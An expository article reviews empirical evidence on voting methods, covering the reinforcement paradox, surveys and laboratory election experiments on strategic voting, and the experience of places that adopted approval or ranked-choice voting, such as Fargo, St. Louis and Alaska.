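McCune and Wilson's 2025 paper concerns the reinforcement paradox, in which a candidate wins in each of two groups of voters but loses when the groups vote together. Nick Resnick won both the two northernmost precincts of his Oakland district and the rest of it, but lost the election to Hutchinson. This can happen under instant-runoff voting because different candidates can be eliminated first in different places. If Hutchinson had reached the final round in both parts, Resnick could not have beaten him in both and lost to him overall. Plurality and the Borda count avoid the paradox because they add up points. For the same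 reason, their precincts can report just totals, while an instant-runoff count needs all the rankings in one place.

McCune and Wilson found that in 103 of 416 elections (25%), including some from Scotland and the American Psychological Association, the voters could be divided into two groups that would each have elected the same losing candidate. They allowed any division, however artificial. When they kept precincts whole, this paradox appeared in only nine of 304 elections (3%). Earlier researchers had simulated two separate electorates and combined them, and one such study found the paradox in about 0.02% of cases. These rates use three definitions of the same paradox, and the precinct rate is the most relevant to a real dispute.

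The same paper tested models of voter preferences against the ballots, again allowing any division of the voters. Impartial culture predicted that the paradox would be possible in every election. A spatial model with one issue and a bell curve of voters predicted 17% of elections, and impartial anonymous culture predicted 25%, almost exactly the observed rate. But none of the models closely matched the data on all four of the paper's measures. In the real elections, whenever the third-place candidate could have won both parts of a divided electorate, the runner-up could have too. In the one-issue models, both were almost never possible in the same election.

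### What ranked ballots leave out

Some voters don't rank every candidate, and counts of head-to-head contests leave out voters who ranked neither candidate, so some preferences are missing. In Alaska this probably doesn't matter. To reverse Begich's lead over Peltola, about 70% of the voters who listed only Palin would have had to prefer Peltola, but fewer than 10% of Palin's supporters who gave a second choice chose Peltola. In Minneapolis, where one of the contests in the cycle was decided by 15 votes, the missing preferences could easily have created or removed the cycle.

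Some rankings are blank because the rules limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows at most three. Dickerson, Martin and McCune used 1,171 real elections to study such limits in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. These limits can change the winner even when voters' preferences stay the same.

Voters also filled in these ballots knowing how officials would count them. Some of the 27,070 Alaskans who ranked Begich first and Palin second may have preferred Palin and voted strategically, and their ballots would look the same as sincere ones. A recount under the Borda count assumes that voters would have cast the same ballots, although the Borda count gives them more reason to rank a strong rival last.

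The rules also affect who is on the ballot. Alaska replaced party primaries with a single primary open to all candidates, which allowed two prominent Republicans to run against Peltola in the same election. Under the old system, the Republicans would have nominated only one of them. Peltola had the most first choices on the 2022 ballots, but that doesn't show that she would have won under plurality with party primaries.

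Rankings don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, so agreement between methods doesn't measure voter satisfaction, and when methods disagree, the ballots can't show which winner was better. Suppose each Alaskan voter's favorite was worth 1 to them, and a candidate they ranked last or left off was worth 0. If a second choice was worth 0.5, Begich had the highest total, and electing Peltola gives a voter satisfaction efficiency of about 5%. If a second choice was worth 0.2, Peltola had the highest total, and her election scores 100%.

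## Surveys, laboratory elections and polling-station trials

Ballot records can't show how the same voters would have filled in a different kind of ballot, so researchers have given people other ballots in surveys, in laboratories, and at polling stations on election day. In the laboratory, participants' pay depends on who wins.

### The 2016 US presidential election under four methods

*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an online survey that 2,347 American adults took in the last days before the 2016 election. Respondents voted under plurality, approval voting, score voting from 0 to 5, and instant-runoff voting with up to three rankings. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much they honestly wanted each candidate to be elected, regardless of the candidate's chances. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, saw four candidates: Hillary Clinton,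 Donald Trump, the Libertarian Gary Johnson and the Green Jill Stein. The others saw nine, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who had lost the Democratic and Republican primaries.

Clinton won under every method when there were four candidates, but with nine the winner depended on the ballot. The table leaves out the four least popular candidates.

| Candidate | Plurality | Approval | Average score | Average honest rating |
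|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 | 2.11 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 | 2.35 |
| Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 | 1.53 |
| Johnson | 4.5% | 12.2% | 1.50 | 1.07 |

Instant-runoff voting eliminated Sanders, who had 28% to Trump's 39% and Clinton's 33%, and Clinton then beat Trump 54 to 46. But Sanders had the highest honest rating and was the Condorcet winner on those ratings, with 54% preferring him to Clinton. If the honest ratings are treated as utilities, Clinton's victory has a voter satisfaction efficiency of about 75%, and a Trump victory would have had about 40%.

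The ranked ballots gave a different result from the ratings, with 51% placing Clinton above Sanders, which made her the Condorcet winner. The limit of three rankings may explain part of the difference, because someone who ranked Trump, Cruz and Johnson could not also show a preference between Clinton and Sanders. A researcher who had only these ballots would have concluded that instant-runoff voting elected the Condorcet winner. The method's excellent record in American ballot archives comes from ballots of the same kind, many with the same limit, so its true record may be somewhat worse.

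Sanders's victory calls for caution for several reasons. In the four-candidate group, Clinton led Trump by seven points, compared with two in the actual popular vote. Republicans had never spent a general-election campaign attacking Sanders, and his ratings might have fallen if they had. Igersheim and colleagues stress that another method would also have changed the candidates and their campaigns. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, designed and commissioned the survey, and Hamlin is one of the paper's four authors.

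The evidence is also weaker for approval voting than for score voting. Clinton was half a point ahead of Sanders in approvals, which is too close to call in a sample of this size. The researchers' summary for the University of Chicago's ProMarket lists Sanders as the winner under both methods before mentioning the tie.

### Whether voters change their standards

Igersheim and colleagues' two lists test whether voters hold their standards fixed when the field changes, because chance alone decided who saw which.

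| Candidate | Average score, four candidates | Average score, nine candidates | Approval, four candidates | Approval, nine candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 42.0% | 33.7% |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 11.5% | 5.1% |

Adding five candidates hardly changed the average scores, but it lowered approval of each of the original four by 6 to 10 points. Scores, unlike approvals, therefore stayed roughly as stable as Balinski and Laraki hoped grades would. The order of the four candidates stayed the same under both methods, but in a closer race, the winner could change if approval fell more for one candidate than for another.

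The scores also contradict the common assumption in simulations that honest voters stretch their scores to fill the scale. In the four-candidate group, 15% of all scores were 5s, an average of 0.6 per ballot, so at least 40% of respondents gave nobody a 5. Real scores may therefore carry more information about strength of feeling than simulated ones, which would help score voting. But these scores didn't decide an election. If they had, respondents might have scored their favorites higher, knowing that a 3 would count for less than another voter's 5 for a rival.

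### Trials at French polling stations

French researchers have run trials alongside presidential elections since 2002, when Balinski, Laraki, Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tested approval voting in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in the town of Orsay. A week before the election, they wrote to all of the roughly 4,700 registered voters to explain the method. On election day, people who had cast their official ballots could vote again in an experimental booth. Baujard and Igersheim's *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (2010) covers this trial and a similar one in 2007. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Đura-Georg Granić used much the same design in Germany.

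Polling-station trials are more realistic than surveys because the participants have just chosen among the same candidates in the official election. But they know that the second ballot does not affect the result.

Approval voting in the 2002 trial changed the order of the candidates. Jacques Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen, who reached the official runoff, turned a larger share of their approvals into official first-round votes than the other candidates did. In the 2012 trial, 2,340 of the roughly 5,000 voters invited in three towns took part. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, compared the official two-round system with ballots on which voters graded each candidate. They found that the two-round system favors "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while grading favors "inclusive" ones, who have some support from a large part of the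 electorate. They attribute the difference to voters' ability to support several candidates on a graded ballot and to the particular pattern of strategic voting under the two-round system.

The American survey fits this description. Clinton and Trump both got many 0s and many 5s, while Sanders's scores were spread more evenly. Of the people who approved Clinton, 52% also approved Sanders, but 4% approved Trump. The pattern supports the simulations in which plurality and runoffs fail to elect broadly acceptable candidates. It doesn't show that these candidates would make better winners, since that depends on how much strong feelings should count.

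Fewer than half of the people invited in 2012 took part, and the three towns in the trial don't vote like France as a whole. *Vote par approbation, vote par note* reports results from the same trial after correcting for both problems. Approval voting still ranked the candidates differently from the official vote, and graded ballots made the difference larger, whichever scale voters used. Official results are a good basis for such corrections because they give each candidate's votes at every polling station and nationwide. But they don't show whether the Chirac or Le Pen voters who volunteer approve more candidates than those who decline. If volunteers are unusually keen on a ballot that lets them support several candidates, the trials overstate how much other voters would use it.

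The design of the ballot matters too, although simulations of score voting usually treat the scale as a detail. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) used the 2017 trial to study the effects of longer scales and negative grades in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. As the title suggests, they considered some of these effects undesirable.

### How many candidates people approve

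The studies that Igersheim and colleagues bring together differ widely on how many candidates the average voter approves.

| Study | Candidates | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2002 | 16 | 3.15 |
| France, 2007 | 12 | 2.23 |
| France, 2012 | 10 | 2.63 |
| France, 2017 | 11 | 2.42 |
| Pennsylvania college students, 1984 | 8 or 9 | 1.8 |
| US survey, 2016, long list | 9 | 1.73 |
| US survey, 2016, short list | 4 | 1.24 |

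In the French trials, between 11% and 26% of ballots approved only one candidate. In the 2016 American survey, 49% of non-blank ballots did so with nine candidates and 74% with four. The question invited respondents to choose as many candidates as they wanted, so the wording probably wasn't the cause. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that French voters are used to first rounds with several serious candidates, while Americans usually choose between two. They also cite a 2016 Gallup poll in which two-thirds of Americans didn't know who Johnson and Stein were. If experience is the main explanation, Americans might approve more candidates after a few elections with approval voting, but a single survey can't show that.

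Quinn's assumption that 60% of voters approve only their favorite is close to the American figure for nine candidates but far too high for France. The survey also gives some support to his finding that approval voting can work well despite this behavior. Half the respondents given the long list approved only one candidate, yet Sanders, who trailed Clinton by 11 points under plurality, drew level with her under approval voting.

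The survey also gives a rough test of the rules that simulated voters follow. With nine candidates, the average honest rating was 1.4, and respondents rated about 3.3 candidates each at 2 or more, so Green-Armytage and colleagues' above-average rule predicts about 3.3 approvals. Respondents actually approved 1.6 candidates each, counting blank ballots. Wolk and colleagues' stricter rule puts the threshold at around 3 for someone whose favorite is a 5. It fits the four-candidate group well, where respondents rated 1.2 candidates at 3 or more and approved 1.15. With nine candidates, it predicts about 2.5 approvals, still well above the actual 1.6.

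Respondents with the long list approved about as many candidates as they had rated 4 or 5, so they seem to have become pickier as the field grew, and by more than either rule predicts. But these comparisons use group averages, and a proper test would apply each rule to each respondent's own ratings.

### Elections for money

In surveys and trials, researchers rely on people's own reports of how much they like a candidate, but in a laboratory the experimenter can set those preferences with payments. If a participant earns $1.60 when Orange wins and $0.30 when Blue wins, those amounts are the participant's utilities, at least if the participant cares only about money. The experimenter therefore knows who the best candidate is and can check whether the participants elect that candidate. Because the preferences are invented, a laboratory experiment can't show how often any pattern of preferences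 occurs outside the laboratory.

*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) studied elections in which a majority was split between two similar candidates, a pattern that had worried Borda in 1770. In each group of 14 voters, four preferred Orange, four preferred Green, and six preferred Blue.

| Voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
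|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue would lose to either rival by eight votes to six, so Blue is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Orange and Green would tie with each other, so there is no Condorcet winner. If everybody votes sincerely under plurality, Blue wins.

The groups held 288 elections, half of them after an opinion poll. The payments total $14.80 if Orange or Green wins and $13.80 if Blue wins, so a Blue win has a voter satisfaction efficiency of −200%. Each method's score therefore depends only on how often Blue won.

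| Method | Blue won, no polls | Blue won, polls | Efficiency, no polls | Efficiency, polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% | 22% | 41% |
| Approval voting | 19% | 15% | 43% | 56% |
| Borda count | 10% | 11% | 71% | 67% |

Plurality did far better than it would have with sincere voters, because the majority learned to unite behind one candidate. Majority voters cast more than a third of their ballots for their second choice. Once Orange or Green had led in a poll or an earlier election, most of the majority backed that candidate, and nearly all of Blue's clear victories came early in a series. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), an earlier study by the same team, found that the winner was usually whichever of the two majority candidates came first on the ballot. Voters who need to agree on a candidate will apparently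 use even ballot order as a signal.

The ranking of the methods is less secure than the table suggests. Only 28 people took part in each combination of method and polling, and the gap between plurality and the other two methods narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The preferences were also close to the worst case for plurality.

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, used a more ordinary political landscape, with five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20 and voters spread evenly along it. Each voter earned 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus their distance from the winner. Groups of 21 or about 63 voters held four elections in a row under each method and saw the result after each one. The experiment had 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal.

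The candidate at 10 is the Condorcet winner and also gives voters the highest total payoff, an average of 14.76 each. The two moderates, at 6 and 14, each give an average of 14.00, and the two extremists, who never won, each give 10.90. A win for either moderate therefore has a voter satisfaction efficiency of 59%.

| Method | Elections | Centrist won | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49% | 79% |
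| Two-round runoff | 92 | 54% | 81% |
| Approval voting | 24 | 79% | 91% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 16 | 0% | 59% |

Instant-runoff voting failed every time because of a center squeeze. When people vote sincerely, the five candidates start out almost level, each with about a fifth of the first choices. When the extremists drop out, their votes pass to the moderates, so the centrist gains none and is eliminated next. Simulations with candidates spread along one line predict this result, and the experiment shows that real people rank candidates sincerely enough for it to happen. But all 16 elections came from four groups of 21 people with the same five candidates, and center squeezes are rare in American ballot records.

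### Who votes strategically

People quickly learned to vote strategically when the calculation was easy, as in Van der Straeten and colleagues' plurality elections. Sincere voting explained 69% of the ballots in the first election of a series but only 45% in the fourth. Strategic voting, meaning the choice that would earn the voter the most given how the others voted, explained 54% in the first and 87% in the fourth.

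The calculation is harder under the two-round runoff. A voter at position 7, for example, has the moderate at 6 as a favorite. If the centrist reaches the second round, the centrist will win and the voter will earn 17. If the two moderates meet instead, the voter has an even chance of earning 19 or 13, an average of 16. This voter should therefore support the centrist in the first round, but moderate voters who faced such a choice voted strategically only 19% of the time. Most voters chose their favorite among the three leading candidates, a rule that explained 76% of the ballots by the fourth election.

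Few people voted strategically under instant-runoff voting. About nine in ten of the comparisons between candidates on their ballots matched their true preferences. Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when it is simple to do so, and otherwise follow a rule of thumb or vote sincerely.

Under approval voting, a strategic voter follows a simple rule. They approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. This rule correctly predicted 87% of decisions about whether to approve a candidate. Voters hardly ever approved one candidate without also approving another they liked better. Wolk and colleagues' simulated voters follow nearly the same rule when they set their approval cutoff between the two most popular candidates, so this evidence supports that part of their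 model well. Honest approval voting, as most simulations define it, may therefore describe only elections in which voters have little idea who will win.

The American survey seems to show much less strategic voting. Under plurality, only 3.7% of respondents with the short list and 5.2% of those with the long list voted for someone other than the candidate they had rated highest. But most people had no reason to, because their favorite was already a frontrunner. Johnson and Stein together got 12% with the short list. If all of the 3.7% were their supporters who had switched to Clinton or Trump, about a quarter of the people who preferred Johnson or Stein voted strategically, ignoring ties. This is the upper limit for the survey, but the share may be higher in real elections. Johnson got 8% in this survey and a little over 3% in the election a few days later.

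A fully strategic voter would give only 0s and 5s under score voting, but nearly half of the respondents' scores were in between. The respondents exaggerated somewhat, giving Sanders 0.37 points more on the score ballot than in the honest rating and Cruz 0.40 more. This evidence suggests that the strategic columns in Smith's and Shentrup's tables, in which every voter exaggerates as much as possible, are too harsh. But it comes from a single hypothetical vote, and the laboratory voters took a few elections to learn plurality strategy.

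Under instant-runoff voting, about a quarter of respondents with the long list did not rank their three highest-rated candidates in order. Igersheim and colleagues could interpret only about a sixth of these ballots as attempts to help or hurt Clinton or Trump. Another 2% of all respondents included the frontrunner they liked less among their three choices. These voters probably misunderstood the method, perhaps fearing that their opposition would not count otherwise.

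The political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki used the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys to calculate how much each would gain by voting strategically instead of sincerely. They allowed for voters' uncertainty about the result and for strategic voting by others. In their summary on the Journal of Politics blog, *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, they report that the average gain is about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting when voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others vote strategically. The gap widens when voters are less certain of the result or when more of them vote strategically.

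Wolk and colleagues found almost the same ratio, 14% to 3%, using a different measure and simulated voters, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the field. But Eggers and Nowacki also found that when everyone else votes sincerely, a larger share of well-informed voters can gain by voting strategically under instant-runoff voting than under plurality, though the gains are smaller.

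People may still vote strategically when they have little incentive to, and a second round doesn't seem to make them more sincere. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2025) uses surveys of 74,063 people in 51 presidential elections in 20 countries. Voters in the first round of a runoff system abandoned weak favorites at least as often as voters under plurality did. Laboratory voters also deserted the extremists under the two-round system. It is less clear whether instant-runoff voters do the same in real elections, because the laboratory experiments tested that system with only a few small groups and respondents to the American survey had nothing at stake.

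A further problem for simulations is that Wolk and colleagues' simulated voters never lie to the pollster, while participants in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment often did. Under the Borda count, 58% of the poll answers from majority voters and 72% of those from Blue's supporters were either blank or ballots that nobody would have had a reason to cast in a single election. Blue's supporters wanted Blue to look weak so that the majority would relax. Under approval voting, the single leader of a poll won the next election outright only 23 times out of 43. One person's answer can move a poll of 14 voters but not a national poll of a thousand people, so false answers are more of a worry for small committees and clubs than for cities.

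The Borda count performed better in the laboratory than theory and simulation suggest. Strategic voting could have made it fail, as it did in some of Quinn's simulations. If all eight majority voters had ranked Blue second, Blue would have had 20 points to about 11 each for Orange and Green. They did so on only 19% of their ballots without polls and 14% with them. They also did it less often when Blue had led the previous poll or election, an adjustment that simulated voters following a fixed rule can't make.

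No one in these studies voted under STAR or a Condorcet method, so the studies don't show whether real voters would use polls as clumsily as Wolk and colleagues' simulated Smith/minimax voters did. If people vote under Smith/minimax as they did under instant-runoff voting in the laboratory, they will mostly rank candidates sincerely, and the method will do better than it did in the simulations with strategic voters.

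## Places that changed their voting method

Binding elections are better than surveys, trials or laboratory elections at showing how people use a new voting method when the result matters. Two US cities, Fargo and St. Louis, have used approval voting to choose officials. Instant-runoff voting, also called ranked-choice voting, has spread further, to Maine, Alaska, New York City and dozens of smaller places.

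### Fargo

In 2016 two members of Fargo's city commission won their seats with 15% and 16% of the vote, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). Voters could choose two candidates for the two seats, so 16% of the votes could mean support from up to 32% of the voters. The low shares still led the city to set up a task force, which recommended approval voting. The commission took no action, so campaigners collected signatures to put it on the ballot. It passed in November 2018 by 30,092 votes to 17,282, as Oxendahl (2025) told the state's legislators in *Approval Voting in North Dakota*.

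Fargo used approval voting three times. The figures below come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020) and the site's pages on the later elections. The candidate counts exclude write-ins.

| Election | Seats | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Winners' share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2020 | 2 | 7 | 18,805 | 2.3 | 55.3%, 52.6% |
| Mayor, 2022 | 1 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.6 | 64.6% |
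| Commission, 2022 | 2 | 15 | 15,090 | 3.1 | Both below 50% |
| Commission, 2024 | 2 | 7 | 14,781 | 2.2 | 46.3%, 44.5% |

Most voters seem to have made little use of the freedom to mark more candidates. They could already mark two commission candidates under the old rule, and with seven on the ballot they marked only slightly more than two. Oxendahl cites a June 2020 poll, published by the Center for Election Science, in which 71% of voters called approval voting easy, 62% said they liked it, and 69% felt they could vote for their favorite without worrying about whether that candidate could win. Approving a favorite is always safe under approval voting, so almost a third of voters either didn't know this or still didn't feel safe.

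The opposition came from the state legislature, where Ben Koppelman, a Republican representative, sponsored a bill to ban approval voting in 2023. The Republican governor, Doug Burgum, vetoed it as an intrusion on local control. Koppelman tried again in 2025, and a new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the bill on April 16, according to the campaign group Reform Fargo. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* prohibits approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office, and voids local ordinances that conflict with it. No place in North Dakota was using ranked-choice voting. The state was the 15th to prohibit it, according to The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025).

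Koppelman argued that voters across the state should have the same right to pick one candidate. He also told MPR News that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. Spatial simulations score a method higher for electing candidates near the middle, so part of this dispute is about values, which more data won't settle.

Fargo returned to plurality voting on June 9, 2026, with five candidates for mayor. Before the vote, the political scientist Andrew Eggers warned that with so many candidates there was a real risk of electing someone with little support. Vote FMWF's *North Dakota Election Results* lists Josh Boschee as the winner with 10,103 votes (46.7%), ahead of Michelle Turnberg with 5,981 and Denise Kolpack with 3,287. If Kolpack had withdrawn and all her supporters had voted for Turnberg, Turnberg would still have lost, with 9,268 votes.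 So no single losing candidate can have been a spoiler, assuming the other voters would not have changed their votes.

The commission race looked more like 2016. The two winners had 17.6% and 17.2% of the votes. If about as many people voted as in the mayoral race, roughly 31% and 30% of voters chose them, compared with 44% to 55% of ballots in 2020 and 2024. Some of the difference arises because letting voters mark more names raises every candidate's share, even if nobody's opinion of the candidates has changed. The higher shares therefore don't prove that approval voting produced winners with broader support.

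### St. Louis

St. Louis also adopted approval voting after an election with a split field. According to MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*, Lyda Krewson, a white moderate, won the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor with 32% of the vote against three prominent African-American candidates. Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)* reports that 68% of voters backed the change in November 2020. All candidates now run in one nonpartisan approval-voting primary in March, and the top two run against each other in April.

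| Primary | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Shares of the two who advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.6 | 57.0%, 46.4% |
| Mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.4 | 68.2%, 33.2% |
| Comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.2 | 49.6%, 48.0% |
| Alderman, Ward 11, 2025 | 3 | 1,152 | 1.1 | 64.6%, 36.6% |

Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer took the first two places in both mayoral primaries. Jones won the 2021 runoff and Spencer the 2025 one.

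approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) breaks down the ballots, and 67% of them approved only one candidate. In the 2016 survey by Igersheim and colleagues, 74% of respondents with a list of four candidates did the same, so the hypothetical ballot was a fairly good guide to the real one. Americans might have been expected to approve more candidates as they got used to the method. So far they haven't. Approvals per ballot fell from 1.6 to 1.4 in St. Louis and stayed about level in Fargo's two seven-candidate commission races. The 2021 St. Louis primary did have three strong candidates, however, which gave voters more reason to approve a second one.

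The breakdown also shows that Spencer would have come first under plurality in 2025. Of the 23,826 people who approved her, 61.2%, or about 14,580, approved nobody else, while Jones had 11,612 approvals in all. Spencer would therefore have led even if everyone who approved both her and another candidate had preferred the other one. Second place is less certain. Michael Butler had 8,701 approvals, and about 6,730 people approved only Jones, so he could have overtaken her if nearly all his supporters had liked him best. But 61% of them also approved Spencer, and many of those must have preferred Spencer.

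St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported that Jones and Butler had each endorsed the other as a second choice in February. Only 27% of Butler's supporters also approved Jones, and only 20% of Jones's also approved Butler. Even when a voting method rewards candidates for cooperating, their supporters may not follow their lead.

In 2024, Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment that banned ranked-choice voting and limited each voter to one vote per office, with an exemption that let St. Louis keep its approval voting primaries. Electowiki's *2021 St. Louis mayoral election* cites a St. Louis Post-Dispatch report of a local effort to repeal approval voting, but the city kept it. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026), which took effect in March 2026, put to voters a charter amendment that would extend the nonpartisan top-two system to special elections for aldermen.

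### Maine and New York City

Maine's voters adopted instant-runoff voting in November 2016. Supporters often cited Paul LePage's election as governor in 2010 with less than 38% of the vote. The state's highest court then advised that Maine's constitution allows a plurality to elect the governor, so the state began using the method for primaries and federal elections but not for general elections for governor. In June 2018, when Mainers first used ranked ballots, they also voted to block a law that would have suspended the method.

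In November 2018, ranked-choice voting changed the winner of a congressional seat in Maine. Bruce Poliquin, the Republican incumbent, led narrowly on first choices, but Jared Golden, a Democrat, passed him after officials transferred the ballots for two independents to those voters' next choices. Poliquin challenged the method in federal court and lost.

In 2019, New York City voters approved instant-runoff voting, with up to five rankings, for primaries and special elections for city offices. In the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams led in first-choice votes and beat Kathryn Garcia in the final round by about 7,200 votes. The Board of Elections had to withdraw a preliminary count because it had mistakenly included about 135,000 test ballots. The mistake was administrative, but voters' confidence in a new method also depends on how well it is run. In an exit poll published by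 supporters of the change, 95% of voters found the ballot simple and 77% wanted to keep using it.

### Alaska

Alaskans adopted their system in 2020 and first used it in 2022. All candidates run in one open primary, and the top four advance to the November general election, where voters rank them. Alaskans have since rejected two attempts to repeal the system (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The first failed in 2024 by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, and the second failed in November 2026 by about 54% to 46%.

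Neither vote tested opinion on instant-runoff voting alone. The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing the sources of campaign money, and its opponents campaigned on those issues too. An Alaskan who disliked ranking candidates but wanted to keep the open primary had to choose which mattered more.

The same election filled three statewide offices. The shares in the table come from Huang (2026), *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, published by FairVote. The winners in the first two rows had a majority of first choices, so the state didn't need to run any rounds, and FairVote counted those transfers itself from the ballot records.

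| Race | Leader on first choices | Result after transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, Democrat, 51.0% | 57.4% to 42.6% |
| US Senate | Mary Peltola, Democrat, 50.1% | 52.1% to 47.9% |
| US House | Nick Begich, Republican, 47.5% | 51.4% to 48.6% |

All three first-choice leaders won, so plurality would have elected the same people from these ballots. Begich kept his House seat under ranked-choice voting, which had eliminated him in August 2022 even though he would have beaten each rival head to head.

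The Senate race put two men named Dan Sullivan on the ballot, the Republican senator and a retired teacher. According to a New York Times investigation described by Percival, operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied any knowledge of this, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. His candidacy did not decide the result, at least on the ballots as cast. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, gives the final count as 144,486 for Peltola and 131,965 for the senator. Since Peltola had a majority of first choices, she would have won even if every other candidate's votes had gone to the senator. After transfers, 34% of the teacher's ballots counted for Peltola and 23% for the senator.

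Huang's figures also suggest why voters leave candidates unranked, a behavior that was important in McCune and colleagues' simulations. In the governor's race, several Republicans urged voters to rank all the Republican candidates, and 67% of voters who put a Republican first ranked a second candidate. Only 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters did. He was the only Democrat and a frontrunner, so his voters had little need of a second choice. In the simulations, where voters stopped ranking depended on how far candidates stood from them. In Alaska, it seems to have depended at least as much on what the parties told voters and whether their favorite was likely to avoid elimination.

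Ease of use is a poor predictor of support. Huang cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of Alaska's voters called ranked-choice voting simple, but 49.9% of those who voted on that year's repeal measure chose to end it.

### Comparisons between places

Alaska had its highest midterm turnout on record in 2026, and a coalition of both parties has led its legislature since the reform. But the state also had a close Senate race that year, and cross-party coalitions had run its House before 2022. Researchers have tried to isolate the method's effects by comparing places that adopted it with similar places that didn't, or by randomly assigning ballots in an experiment. Nearly all of this work concerns instant-runoff voting.

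The most favorable evidence is about campaigns. For *Campaign civility under preferential and plurality voting* (2016), Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey surveyed residents of cities with ranked ballots and of comparable cities without them. Residents of the cities with ranked ballots reported less negative campaigning and were more satisfied with how candidates behaved. This fits the theory that candidates who insult a rival risk losing second-choice votes from that rival's supporters. But the survey measured only what residents noticed, and cities that adopt ranked ballots may have had milder politics to begin with.

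Experimental results have been less favorable to ranked-choice voting. In the survey experiment in Jesse Clark's *Rank Deficiency?* (2020), the MIT study that critics cite, people who used a ranked ballot reported lower confidence and satisfaction than those who voted under plurality, found the ballot harder to use, and were more inclined to think the process was slanted against their party. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Attitudes toward Democracy in the United States* (2017), Lindsay Nielson found that taking part in a mock ranked-choice election didn't make people more likely to prefer the method or to think its results fair.

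Because participants were randomly assigned, these results can't be explained by the kind of place that adopts the reform, as the city survey results might be. But the participants voted in a made-up election with an unfamiliar ballot, and some of their discomfort may wear off. The findings don't contradict the work on civility, because a voter can welcome a more polite campaign and still trust the count less.

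Ranked-choice voting seems to have little effect on turnout. In *Voter Participation with Ranked Choice Voting in the United States* (2016), David Kimball and Joseph Anthony found no strong effect compared with plurality, but higher turnout where ranked ballots replaced a separate runoff, because fewer people vote when they have to come back a second time. In *Writing the Rules to Rank the Candidates* (2016), however, Jason McDaniel linked San Francisco's change to lower turnout among some groups, including Black voters, and to a wider gap between habitual voters and everyone else.

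The evidence is mixed on whether ranked-choice voting changes who runs and who wins. Sarah John, Haley Smith and Elizabeth Zack (2018) found that women were more likely to win after cities in the San Francisco Bay Area adopted it. Jonathan Colner, in *Running Toward Rankings*, found that more candidates run at first, but that many of the newcomers have little chance of winning and the increase fades. In New York City, women won a majority of council seats for the first time in 2021, the first year of citywide ranked ballots. The effect of the ballots is hard to isolate, however, because term limits had left most seats open that year and the city had recently expanded public funding for campaigns.

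### Why these records don't rank the methods

The places described here have used only a few voting methods. None has used score voting, majority judgment or Smith/minimax, and voters in Eugene, Oregon, rejected STAR in 2024. Some of these methods did best in simulations. Two cities have used approval voting, and one of them has stopped. The field evidence therefore provides some information about how instant-runoff voting compares with plurality or a two-round runoff, but very little about the comparisons on which the simulations disagree most.

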